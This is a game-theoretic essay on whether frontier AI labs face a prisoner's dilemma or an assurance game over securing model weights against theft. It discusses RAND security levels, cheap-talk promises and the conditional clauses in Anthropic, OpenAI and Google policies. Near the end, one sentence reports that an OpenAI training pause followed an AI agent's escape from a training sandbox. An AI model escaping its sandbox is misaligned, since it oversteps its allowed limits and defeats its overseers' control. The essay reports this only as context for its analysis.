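Unlike the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model, the two countries in the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues are in a race. They compete to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that finishes first gets a prize A, and the other gets a smaller prize B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm h, which covers misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

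Treating the baseline pace as complying gives these payoffs:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − h
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − h
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − h

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than h and a coordination game, in Abraham and colleagues' terms, if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

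| Shared harm | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| h = 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 | Assurance game |

Abraham and colleagues summarise this as a comparison between the benefits of being first and the risks of accelerating. The formula favours cooperation more than this summary suggests. First place is worth 80 more than second, but a shared harm of just over 16 is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, because accelerating improves a lab's odds of coming first without guaranteeing it. If accelerating raised those odds only from 50% to 55%, a harm of just over 4 would be enough.

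Restraint still requires a lot of trust. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries will suffer h regardless, so accelerating too gains a country 16 however large h is. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a country believes the chance of the other's restraint is above 16/h, which is 80% at h = 20 and 25% at h = 64. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's conduct, and also study a version of the game in which the choice is repeated.

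Here too, the assurance game depends on assuming that a second careless party does no extra damage. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. If each accelerating country added its own harm h, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for h below 16, and above 16 restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. In both cases it would no longer be an assurance game, just as when a lab can lose L twice.

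### Putting the race and the theft together

RAND's model applies to lab security only by analogy. Its players are countries, which Abraham and colleagues assume guide their companies' choices, and they weigh speed against reducing risk in general. The model also assumes that the shared harm falls equally on both sides, whereas a lab whose weights were stolen would normally suffer more than its rival. RAND's model leaves out this private loss, and Kunreuther and Heal's has no prize for finishing first.

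The interdependent security model can easily include a race. Let g be the value of the competitive edge a lab gains by cutting corners while its rival complies, and suppose the rival loses the same amount. In RAND's model, this edge is worth the same whatever the other side does, so it acts like an addition to the cost of security, c. With the original numbers, the labs are in an assurance game when c + g is between 10 and 20, and in a prisoner's dilemma when c + g is above 20 and c is below 60. The last condition doesn't include g because neither lab gains on the other when both cut corners.

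At a security cost of 15, an edge worth just over 5 is therefore enough to turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's formula put the edge at 16 with the numbers above, but skimping on security probably speeds up a lab much less than abandoning risk reduction altogether.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe, mainly a loss of control over AI. In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research effort would extend it to 69 months. Gan divides the extra risk from racing between two causes, the contest for the prize and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest accounts for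 65% of the extra risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

These results are suggestive at best for security, because the model doesn't include theft and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their computing power for research. Still, they are a reason not to assume that spillovers matter more than the race.

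Theft can also reduce the advantage of winning. In the simulated races described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players commonly stole weights or secrets, and late in the game some victims faced the prospect that all their work had been for nothing. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, the gap between A and B narrows, so poor security leaves less to gain from accelerating. In the RAND example, a 50% chance that theft would leave both sides with equal prizes would cut the gain from 16 to 8.

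### Thieves who choose their target

So far p has been a fixed number, which assumes that thieves don't respond to a lab's security. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) points out that Kunreuther and Heal's model contains no attacker. Kunreuther and Heal do observe, in a separate discussion of burglars, that a burglar who sees an alarm on one house will often try another. A lab that visibly improves its security might likewise divert thieves to its rival.

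The effect on best replies depends on how thieves respond to good security and whether one stolen model is enough for them. Suppose again that L is 100, that thieves rob each lab with probability 0.2 if both are careless, and that half of the thefts from one lab also cause the other a loss of 100. The table gives the compliance costs below which a lab does better by complying.

| Thieves' behaviour | If the rival complies | If the rival cuts corners | Both prefer mutual compliance |
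|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thieves attack each lab | Below 20 | Below 18 | Below 28 |
| One thief picks a lab at random, and gives up if it is secure | Below 20 | Below 20 | Below 30 |
| One thief turns to the softer lab | Below 40 | Below 10 | Below 30 |

The small assurance region disappears if the thief needs only one model and gives up when blocked. With at most one theft, a lab cannot suffer both its own theft and a spillover from a theft at its rival, so its security is worth 20 whatever the rival does. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, reach the same conclusion for a single attack when security gives no protection against spillovers. In their model, a defender gains from paying for security only if its chance of being the target exceeds c/(p̂L), where p̂ is the chance that an attack on an unsecured target succeeds. If half of these attacks succeed and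 security costs 15, a defender's chance of being the target must exceed 30%.

When the thief turns to the softer lab, each lab's choice depends much more on the other's. A lab that cuts corners alone draws all the attacks, and its expected loss rises from 20 to 40. A lab that complies alone sends the thief to its rival, but half the thefts there still hurt it. If complying costs 25, the labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma if a separate thief attacked each. When one thief seeks out the softer lab, each lab's best reply is to do what the other does, as in an assurance game. (T is now below P, which the strict definition of an assurance game doesn't allow, but the equilibria are the same.) Complying is a lab's best choice only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to comply.

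Whether mutual compliance benefits the labs depends on its cost. Between 10 and 30, both labs would gain if both complied, but they may not, which would leave them with too little security. Between 30 and 40, mutual compliance is still an equilibrium, but each lab would be better off if neither paid. Each keeps paying only to avoid being the easier target. This helps to explain why writers on security disagree about whether firms invest too much or too little. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that firms overinvest in their own defences because each benefits from pushing attackers towards others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also mentions this diversion, but adds that interdependence between security systems probably leaves uncoordinated investment far below the efficient level. The same model can produce overinvestment or underinvestment, depending on the cost.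 Overinvestment here means spending more than is best for the two labs, since the public still gains if the thief leaves with nothing.

Thieves may also respond by giving up. Chan and colleagues find that if an attacker can choose at most one target, and attacking and defending are each sometimes worthwhile, no fixed set of choices is stable. If every lab were secure, the thief would stay away, and each lab would be tempted to stop paying for security. If the labs then became careless, the thief would come back. In every equilibrium, therefore, some players choose at random. A lab can't randomly change its security from day to day, so this result is perhaps better read as a warning that labs have a reason to relax their security when attacks stop.

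Strong security at one lab doesn't always divert attackers to a weaker one. According to *The Adversarial Discount*, attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, which may not be the weakest. A state that wants the best model may keep attacking a well-defended leader if the next lab's model is much worse. Diversion also requires thieves to know which lab is less secure. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on Lojack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars, whose buyers received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, so it protected other people's cars too. A lab that keeps its security secret may discourage theft from the whole industry, but it gets less of the benefit itself, so it has less reason to pay for security.

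## The arguments for each reading of the labs' situation

Outsiders don't know what security costs a lab, how likely a theft is or how much a lead is worth, so arguments about which game the labs are in mostly start from general premises about AI development. Some of the most popular premises are true in both games, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

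The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Strong security slows research.
2. Most of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the lab.
3. Even a small lead over rivals is worth a great deal.
4. A lab can cut corners without anyone outside noticing.

If all this is true, a lab that neglects security gains speed, bears little of the harm and escapes punishment, whether or not its rivals comply.

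The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives good reason to think that the strongest security slows research. Under the draft, staff must test and sign all code before it runs near the weights. Large transfers between sites must go on encrypted physical media because the link out of each weight store is deliberately slow, which may rule out training one model across several sites. They speculate that a lab might manage some of this training by carrying data between sites once a day.

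Money is a smaller obstacle for the richest labs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. That can pay for many guards and buildings, but it can't recover months lost to security work.

One objection is that the delay may be smaller than it looks. The lower RAND levels hardly slow labs down, and the SL5 draft lets AI models run their research experiments outside the enclaves that hold the weights. A lab would also lose fewer customers by cutting its best models off from the internet once those models are most useful for research inside the company. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, so public funding could cover part of the expense. But a government can't give back lost research time,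 and SL5 would take that time when AI-run research makes each month most valuable. The premise that security causes a large delay therefore seems weak for SL2 and SL3, but strong for SL5.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, give the fullest treatment of who bears the harm. They expect AI companies to underinvest in protecting outsiders because the harm may be spread over many people and hard to trace to one company, and because a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Drug makers also race to market, but regulation and liability make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

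This premise can prove too much, though. In a prisoner's dilemma, both labs would rather both comply than both cut corners, and they wouldn't if nearly all the harm fell on the public. Take the model of interdependent security with a 20% chance of theft, half of thefts spilling over to the rival, and security that costs 15. The game then depends on L, the lab's own loss from a theft:

| Lab's own loss L | Game |
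|---|---|
| Above about 83 | Complying always pays |
| 75 to 83 | Assurance game |
| 54 to 75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Below about 54 | Neither lab wants security, even if both would have it |

The prisoner's dilemma reading requires that labs suffer a moderate loss. If they suffer very little, they have no dilemma, because neither would keep its pledge even if the other kept its pledge in return.

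The evidence that labs value a lead is now stronger. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI develop better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do research on their own was accelerating. If each model helps to build the next, a small head start could grow.

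Askell and colleagues are less sure that being first is an advantage. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market, and some studies of other industries find that they often do better. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that dismantling safety oversight does not bring security through dominance in AI, although the essay is about governments dropping regulation, not companies dropping security measures. Askell and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that companies can want to stay ahead even if the race has no finish line or permanent winner, especially when the gaps between them are small.

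A valuable lead is also a valuable thing to lose, however, and the pessimistic argument tends to leave this out. Suppose that two labs have equal chances of winning a lead if both comply, and that a theft would wipe the lead out. Cutting corners adds s to a lab's chance of winning but exposes it to theft with probability p. The lab then wins and keeps the lead with probability (½ + s)(1 − p), compared with ½ if it complies. Cutting corners improves its chances only if

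s > p / (2(1 − p)).

If the chance of theft is 20%, cutting corners must add at least 12.5 percentage points to the chance of winning to be worthwhile. If it is 2%, about one point is enough. These thresholds don't depend on the value of the lead. A bigger prize doesn't by itself make cutting corners more tempting, because it raises both the potential gain and the potential loss. The choice depends on whether cutting corners does more to win the lead than to lose it. This calculation leaves out the money saved, which favours cutting corners.

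Labs can hide a good deal about their security, so it is hard to dispute that they could cut corners unseen. But secrecy alone doesn't make cutting corners attractive. It removes a punishment for doing so, and it also prevents an honest lab from showing that it complies, which makes pledges fragile in an assurance game too.

### The case for an assurance game

The more hopeful argument also has four premises:

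1. A lab would itself lose a great deal if thieves took its weights.
2. It holds back on security mainly because its rivals might not follow.
3. A delay that every lab accepts costs none of them its place.
4. All the labs gain if weights don't spread.

Both sides accept the last two premises, which show that labs would prefer mutual compliance to mutual corner-cutting (R > P). That is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. An assurance game further requires that a lab prefer mutual compliance to cutting corners while the others comply (R > T), and the argument for that must rest almost entirely on the claim about the lab's own loss.

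For a model that can do research, the loss could be very large, because the thief gets something like a staff of AI researchers as well as a product to copy. The pessimist can answer that the chance of theft may still be low, or that labs may think it is. The pessimist can also answer that a possible loss is a reason to buy security only if the security would prevent it. If a lab mainly fears a top state, and that state can get through SL4, then SL4 takes up research time without stopping the attacker the lab fears most. Such a lab might reasonably prefer either SL2 or SL5 to SL3 or SL4.

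The labs' own writing gives some support to the claim that they hold back because of their rivals. Anthropic attributes its retreat from unilateral promises to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this hadn't yet happened. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the old policy presented some of today's industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. Since Anthropic still promises its existing protections unconditionally, it seems to treat cheaper security as worthwhile for its own sake and more expensive security as something to do alongside other labs.

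A lab in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same explanation. In the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a forum post about the change, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound them to the mast. Holden Karnofsky, who defends the new policy, replies that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses, including one that would let a company stop complying if a noncompliant developer came close to building a more capable model. This dispute is mostly about what Anthropic had promised. It can't settle what Anthropic wants, because a lab would have reason to drop an unconditional promise whether or not it was willing to match its rivals.

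Labs might also want to cooperate but fear the legal consequences. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when this is clearly beneficial. If so, a lack of coordination is weaker evidence of a temptation to defect than it seems.

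The idea that a shared delay would leave the labs' ranking unchanged comes from the logic of a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues point out that if every company skimps on safety, each ends up in about the same position as if none had, but with riskier systems. In practice, the same rule slows some labs more than others. The SL5 limits on transfers slow a lab that trains across several sites more than a lab with one huge data centre. Developers outside the agreement don't have to slow down at all. If the best downloadable models are less than a year behind, a shared delay of three months uses up more than a quarter of the gap. But some outsiders may be relying on theft to catch up, and strong security would slow them down.

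Mutual compliance may make security cheaper. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible common regime wouldn't need to protect their weights from each other. This would raise R, the payoff from mutual compliance, but it would probably do little to reduce the threat from foreign intelligence services that makes SL5 so expensive.

### The argument for coordinating on SL5

People who want much stronger security often argue that because it is costly, labs need to coordinate on it. A full version of the argument starts from the claim that the labs' published policies promise at most SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI, and that this is far too little. If thieves can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't prioritize safety much without someone overtaking it.

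A lab also can't reach SL5 on short notice, because preparation probably takes a couple of years and rushing it is likely to be prohibitively expensive. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, which leaves little time. Labs should therefore start the slow parts of the work now so that they can switch to SL5 quickly later.

On this view, SL5 would be very burdensome, especially because it slows development, and a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive, except perhaps in winning government work. So companies don't plan to adopt it, and strong security requires coordination. Until companies coordinate, each should say publicly what security it would think appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit when it falls short of that. A company also can't easily prove how secure it is, so its competitors will reasonably worry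 that it is cutting corners, even if it isn't.

This argument fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. The step about competition shows only that complying alone is worse for a lab than cutting corners along with everyone else (P > S), which is true in either game. The argument doesn't establish what a lab would do if its rivals had already moved to SL5. The word "coordination" doesn't settle this either, because labs in an assurance game coordinate by reassuring each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they need somebody to punish cheating.

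The worry about rivals secretly cutting corners fits the assurance game better, since a lab that would cut corners anyway has no need to know what others are doing. The claim about slow development fits a prisoner's dilemma better. If SL5 slows research, a lab can get ahead by dropping it even after its rivals have adopted it. Daily use of SL5 therefore seems closer to a prisoner's dilemma, unless labs think a theft is likely enough to cancel that gain. The case for a prisoner's dilemma is much weaker for the preparations, which mostly cost money.

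### Two accounts of when rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation on responsible AI development more likely. Responsible development, as they use the term, includes security, safety and effects on society. The conditions match those Jervis listed for states, and the examples here apply them to the security of model weights.

| Condition | In the game | Example for weight security |
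|---|---|---|
| High trust | b is high | A lab has good evidence that rivals keep their promises |
| Shared upside | R is high | Customers pay more when the whole industry is secure |
| Low exposure | S isn't very low | A subsidy covers most of the cost of complying alone |
| Low advantage | T is low | A lab that cuts corners alone loses government contracts |
| Shared downside | P is low | Thefts from careless labs would hurt all of them badly |

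Trust makes no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Only a higher payoff for shared compliance (R) or a lower payoff for cutting corners while others comply (T) can turn that game into an assurance game. A big enough subsidy for a lone complier, or a bad enough outcome when nobody complies, turns it into Chicken instead. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Someone who doesn't know which game the labs are in should therefore probably start with rewards for shared compliance and penalties for cutting corners.

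They also use "collective action problem" more loosely than usual. Their use covers cases where each company expects to do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do, as well as cases where defecting pays whatever the others do. Two labs in an assurance game that distrust each other have a collective action problem in this sense, so readers can't tell from Anthropic's use of the phrase which game the company thinks it is in.

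Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, because racing to superintelligence carries three dangers: a war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the collapse of liberal democracy in the state that wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also propose in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

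In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the only reading of their table that fits the text, a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that believes the chance of its rival holding back is more than 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because the equilibrium in which both hold back is so much better than the one in which both race.

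This is right for their numbers, but the states they describe fear being at a rival's mercy more than almost anything else. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 58%.

Weight security is a harder case than superintelligence. A state that builds superintelligence alone may destroy itself, so the payoff from defecting alone (T) is far below the payoff from mutual cooperation (R). If only one lab skimps on security, it will often suffer no harm. If T were 9 instead of 2 in the original example, the threshold would be 50%, and if T were above 10, the labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Weight security is also harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check for a superintelligence project because it would look different from civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. But a lab's security is part of all its daily work, and an inspector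 who learns enough to judge it may learn enough to help someone steal the weights.

### One sincere lab and one tempted lab

One tempted lab is enough to make a pledge fail, even if the other is sincere. If A has the assurance payoffs used earlier and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, their situation is as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B (tempted) complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
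| A (sincere) complies | 4, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

Lab B cuts corners whatever lab A does, so lab A cuts corners too, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. An outsider who sees both labs break their pledges can't tell which one would have kept its pledge if the other had.

The pledge can fail even if neither lab is tempted. Suppose both labs are sincere, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is tempted. Each then puts the probability that its rival complies at 60% or less, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so both cut corners. Reassurance would be enough here, but it would do nothing for the pair in the table.

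Differences in opinion about risk can produce the mixed case even if the labs don't differ in character. Askell and colleagues note that a company that sees less danger also thinks it has less to lose by failing to reciprocate, and more cautious companies then expect it to let them down. Before the policy changed, Karnofsky had raised a related worry that patchy enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that it has catastrophic risk under control. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors is lax or keeps its measures secret.

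### Leaders and followers

A lab with a long lead is in the best position to comply, because it has the most to lose from a theft and a delay is less likely to push it out of first place. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to make cooperation harder, and note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. Anthropic's policy similarly promises that, if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

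A lab behind the leader has less worth stealing and more to gain from speed. It may even benefit if the leader's weights leak, because it could catch up at no expense. Everyone else who got a copy would benefit too, so leaks are a poor basis for a strategy. Still, the possibility weakens the premise that all labs gain when weights don't spread.

If the leader moves first and the follower can see what it does, the leader complies in the assurance game but cuts corners in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game used here, the leader can expect the follower to match its compliance, so it gets 4 by complying and 2 by cutting corners, and it doesn't need any trust to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower takes advantage of a leader that complies, so the leader gets 0 by complying and 1 by cutting corners.

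Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is lax or secretive. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. The close race is probably the case that matters most, since a few months gained by skimping on security are most likely to decide who leads when labs are nearly even.

### Observations that would separate the readings

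A lab's support for common rules doesn't show which game it is in. In an assurance game, a lab would support them because they reassure it about its rivals, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would support them because they bind its rivals, even though they would bind it too. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for regulating large developers, which would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, are therefore consistent with either reading (Anthropic, 2026).

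A broken pledge is also weak evidence of which game the labs are in, because a lab may fail to keep up. In *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, the Associated Press (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A lab in that position might miss its security target without deciding to cut corners.

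Whether a lab prepares for SL5 is better evidence of its preferences. Thiergart and colleagues say that labs must plan buildings and hardware years ahead and talk to chip makers while the chips are still in design. This costs money but doesn't slow research much. A lab that would adopt SL5 if its rivals did therefore has a reason to prepare, whereas a lab that would cut corners whatever its rivals did has little reason to, unless it expects a government to require SL5. If a lab with many billions in the bank makes no preparations, that is some evidence that it would be tempted to cut corners even if its rivals adopted SL5, although it may just think SL5 is unachievable.

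The best test is how a lab responds to reliable news about its rival:

| What the lab learns | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Complying always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival has raised its security | Raises its own | Keeps it low | Has already raised it |
| Its rival has cut corners | Lowers its own | Has already lowered it | Keeps it high |

In its policy, Anthropic promises something close to the assurance response. The company says it will match its competitors if they all have strong measures. It also says it will make a significant effort to match any single competitor's clearly better measure if the cost is comparable, though not necessarily by delaying a model. But the test requires evidence of behaviour, and the policy's changelog, which runs from September 2023 to July 2026, doesn't give a rival's better security as the reason for any change. In May 2025 the company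 narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, citing its own assessment of the threats.

A lab that matches a rival's security improvements isn't necessarily playing an assurance game. Both labs may be responding to a new law, a demand from a large customer or a theft elsewhere, so the rival's improvement has to be the only thing that has changed. A lab tempted to break its pledge may also comply for a while because it fears retaliation. That fear wouldn't explain matching by a lab that could see its rival's security but whose own security was hidden from the rival. If a later audit showed that such a lab had raised its security to match, that would be good evidence for the assurance reading.

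## What a plain promise and a conditional promise can change

Until a lab gets reliable information about its rival's security, the rival's word is almost all the evidence it has. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff and nobody enforces it. A security pledge is close to cheap talk on the day a company publishes it. In the simplest case, two labs both promise to comply, choose once whether to keep the promise, and never see what the other did.

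### A promise that nobody can check

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the promise changes nothing. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), lab A would benefit if B believed the promise and complied, because A could then cut corners and get 5 instead of 1. But B cuts corners whether or not it believes A.

In the assurance game (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), B complies if it thinks A is at least 2/3 likely to comply. Both labs want the same outcome and lack only confidence in each other, so a promise might help. Suppose B puts the chance at 50% and A's promise raises it to 70%. B then complies. If A foresees this, it complies too, and each lab's payoff rises from 2 to 4.

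### Aumann's objection

The economist Robert Aumann questioned that step in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A's promise should make B more confident only if A would be less likely to make it when planning to break it. In the assurance game, A wants B to comply in either case:

| A's plan | A's payoff if B complies | A's payoff if B cuts corners | A's gain from B's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
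| Comply | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cut corners | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Because T is greater than P, even a lab that plans to cut corners gains 1 if it can persuade its rival to comply. It will therefore make the same promise as an honest lab, and B learns nothing from it.

Suppose B is initially 50% confident that the other lab will comply, and that a lab that means to comply always promises to. By Bayes' rule, the promise raises B's confidence to at least 2/3 only if labs that mean to cut corners make it at most half the time. If they always make it, B's confidence stays at 50%. The Seoul commitments have this weakness, since a promise that most leading developers make is poor evidence of which of them will keep it.

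Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin gave the best-known reply in *Cheap Talk* (1996), which distinguishes self-signalling promises from self-committing ones. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker would want others to believe it only when it is true, and Aumann's argument shows that A's promise lacks this property. It is, however, self-committing, meaning that being believed gives A a reason to keep it. Once B believes A and complies, A gets 4 by complying and 3 by cutting corners, so even a lab that had planned to cut corners would do better to comply. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help the players, and some laboratory experiments support them.

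Their reply depends on A expecting B to believe the promise. If A thinks B is less than 2/3 likely to believe the promise and act on it, A does better to cut corners despite its promise. B can work this out and so has reason to doubt the promise, which means that talk works best between labs that already expect it to work.

The reply also assumes that A can still change its plan after speaking. If A fixed its security budget before making the promise, being believed won't change the budget, and Aumann's objection applies in full. A lab can tighten staff access within weeks of a pledge, but SL5 requires special buildings and hardware, so the lab may have decided whether to pursue it years before.

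The objection also fails when T is below P. Suppose a single thief targets whichever lab is less secure. If each lab has an income of 100 and security costs 25, a lab that cuts corners alone gets 60, because it draws all the attacks, while two labs that both cut corners get 70 each. A lab planning to cut corners would then prefer its rival to do the same. It has no reason to talk the rival into complying, so a promise meant to do that is believable. Spillovers reverse this preference. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, with security costing 15, a careless lab gets 80 if its rival complies and only 40 if it doesn't, so it could gain a lot from an empty promise. Aumann's objection is therefore strongest where one lab's carelessness does the most harm to others, which is also where pledges would be most useful.

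### Promises backed by a cost

A lab can make itself more believable by giving something up. Suppose that both labs would otherwise have cut corners and received 2 each, but A first makes a visible sacrifice of 1.5, in the same units as the payoffs. If A then cuts corners, it gets at most 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would have received without the sacrifice. It can get more than 2 only by complying, which can bring it 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. B can therefore infer that A means to comply. Any sacrifice between 1 and 2 supports the same inference.

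The inference fails if A might have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A tempted lab gets 5 rather than 1 if it fools a sincere rival, so it would give up as much as 4 to do so. A sincere lab would give up no more than 2. With these numbers, a tempted lab would match any sacrifice a sincere lab would make, so a rival can treat a sacrifice as proof of A's good faith only if it already knows which game A is in.

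Anthropic's November 2026 announcement was closer to a costly act than to a plain promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a set of voluntary steps. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He calls this delay very substantial given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and adds that no incident prompted it.

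Six weeks of lost time is better evidence than a sentence in a policy. But part of that loss was the work of complying, which gave the company security it wanted anyway. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the reason, and a developer could present an ordinary delay as caution. In the same month, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That pause followed an AI agent's escape from a training sandbox, so it shows how OpenAI reacts to an accident more than what it would give up for security when nothing has gone wrong.

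### A conditional promise as a written best reply

A lab can also promise to comply on condition that its rival does. In the assurance game, this promise states the lab's best reply, so keeping it requires no sacrifice. If B believes A's promise, B learns that A isn't tempted to exploit a compliant rival.

A's promise to match B is more valuable in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game, but it is harder to believe. If B moved first and were sure that A would match it, B would get 3 by complying and 1 by cutting corners, so it would comply. But A would then get 5 by breaking its promise and only 3 by keeping it.

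Leaders who dislike breaking their word could close that gap, but the effect depends on how the promise is worded. Suppose that breaking a promise lowers a lab's payoff by k, through embarrassment or conscience. A lab breaks an unconditional promise whenever it cuts corners, so both T and P fall by k. Once k is above 2, the lab complies whatever its rival does, even if the rival exploits it and leaves it with 0. A lab breaks a conditional promise only if it cuts corners against a compliant rival, so T falls and P doesn't. With k = 3, the payoffs become R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is an assurance game with a belief threshold of 50%. The conditional promise protects the lab from exploitation but brings back the equilibrium in which both labs cut corners.

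That equilibrium is easy to overlook because both labs are keeping their promises. If A and B each promise to match the other's security, they can do so while both have poor security. The same holds at every RAND level, so two labs that match each other can stay at SL2 or at SL4 for years, and their promises don't require them to move from one to the other.

### What the three companies have written

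Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published clauses that depend on what competitors do, and the three work differently.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. It now recommends "Security level 2+" for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. That level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The levels for models that speed up or automate AI research haven't changed.

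Google can pass without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching or exceeding the level applied to other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best-protected similar model, the average or the worst. If a Google model called for SL4 while every comparable model was secured at SL3, SL3 would be enough for Google to continue developing and deploying it. Google can also pass by deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It does note that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

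OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a narrower permission. If another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet the following conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
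- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to validate this.

The word "safeguards" in the clause probably covers the protection of weights, because OpenAI uses it in the next passage for both safety and security controls. However, other parts of the framework list security separately.

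The 2025 clause on rivals still seems to be current, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after its Astra model neared the top danger level for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, placed Astra at the top level, "Critical", under the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became so capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices. A separate document from May 2026 explains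 how OpenAI (2026) meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation.

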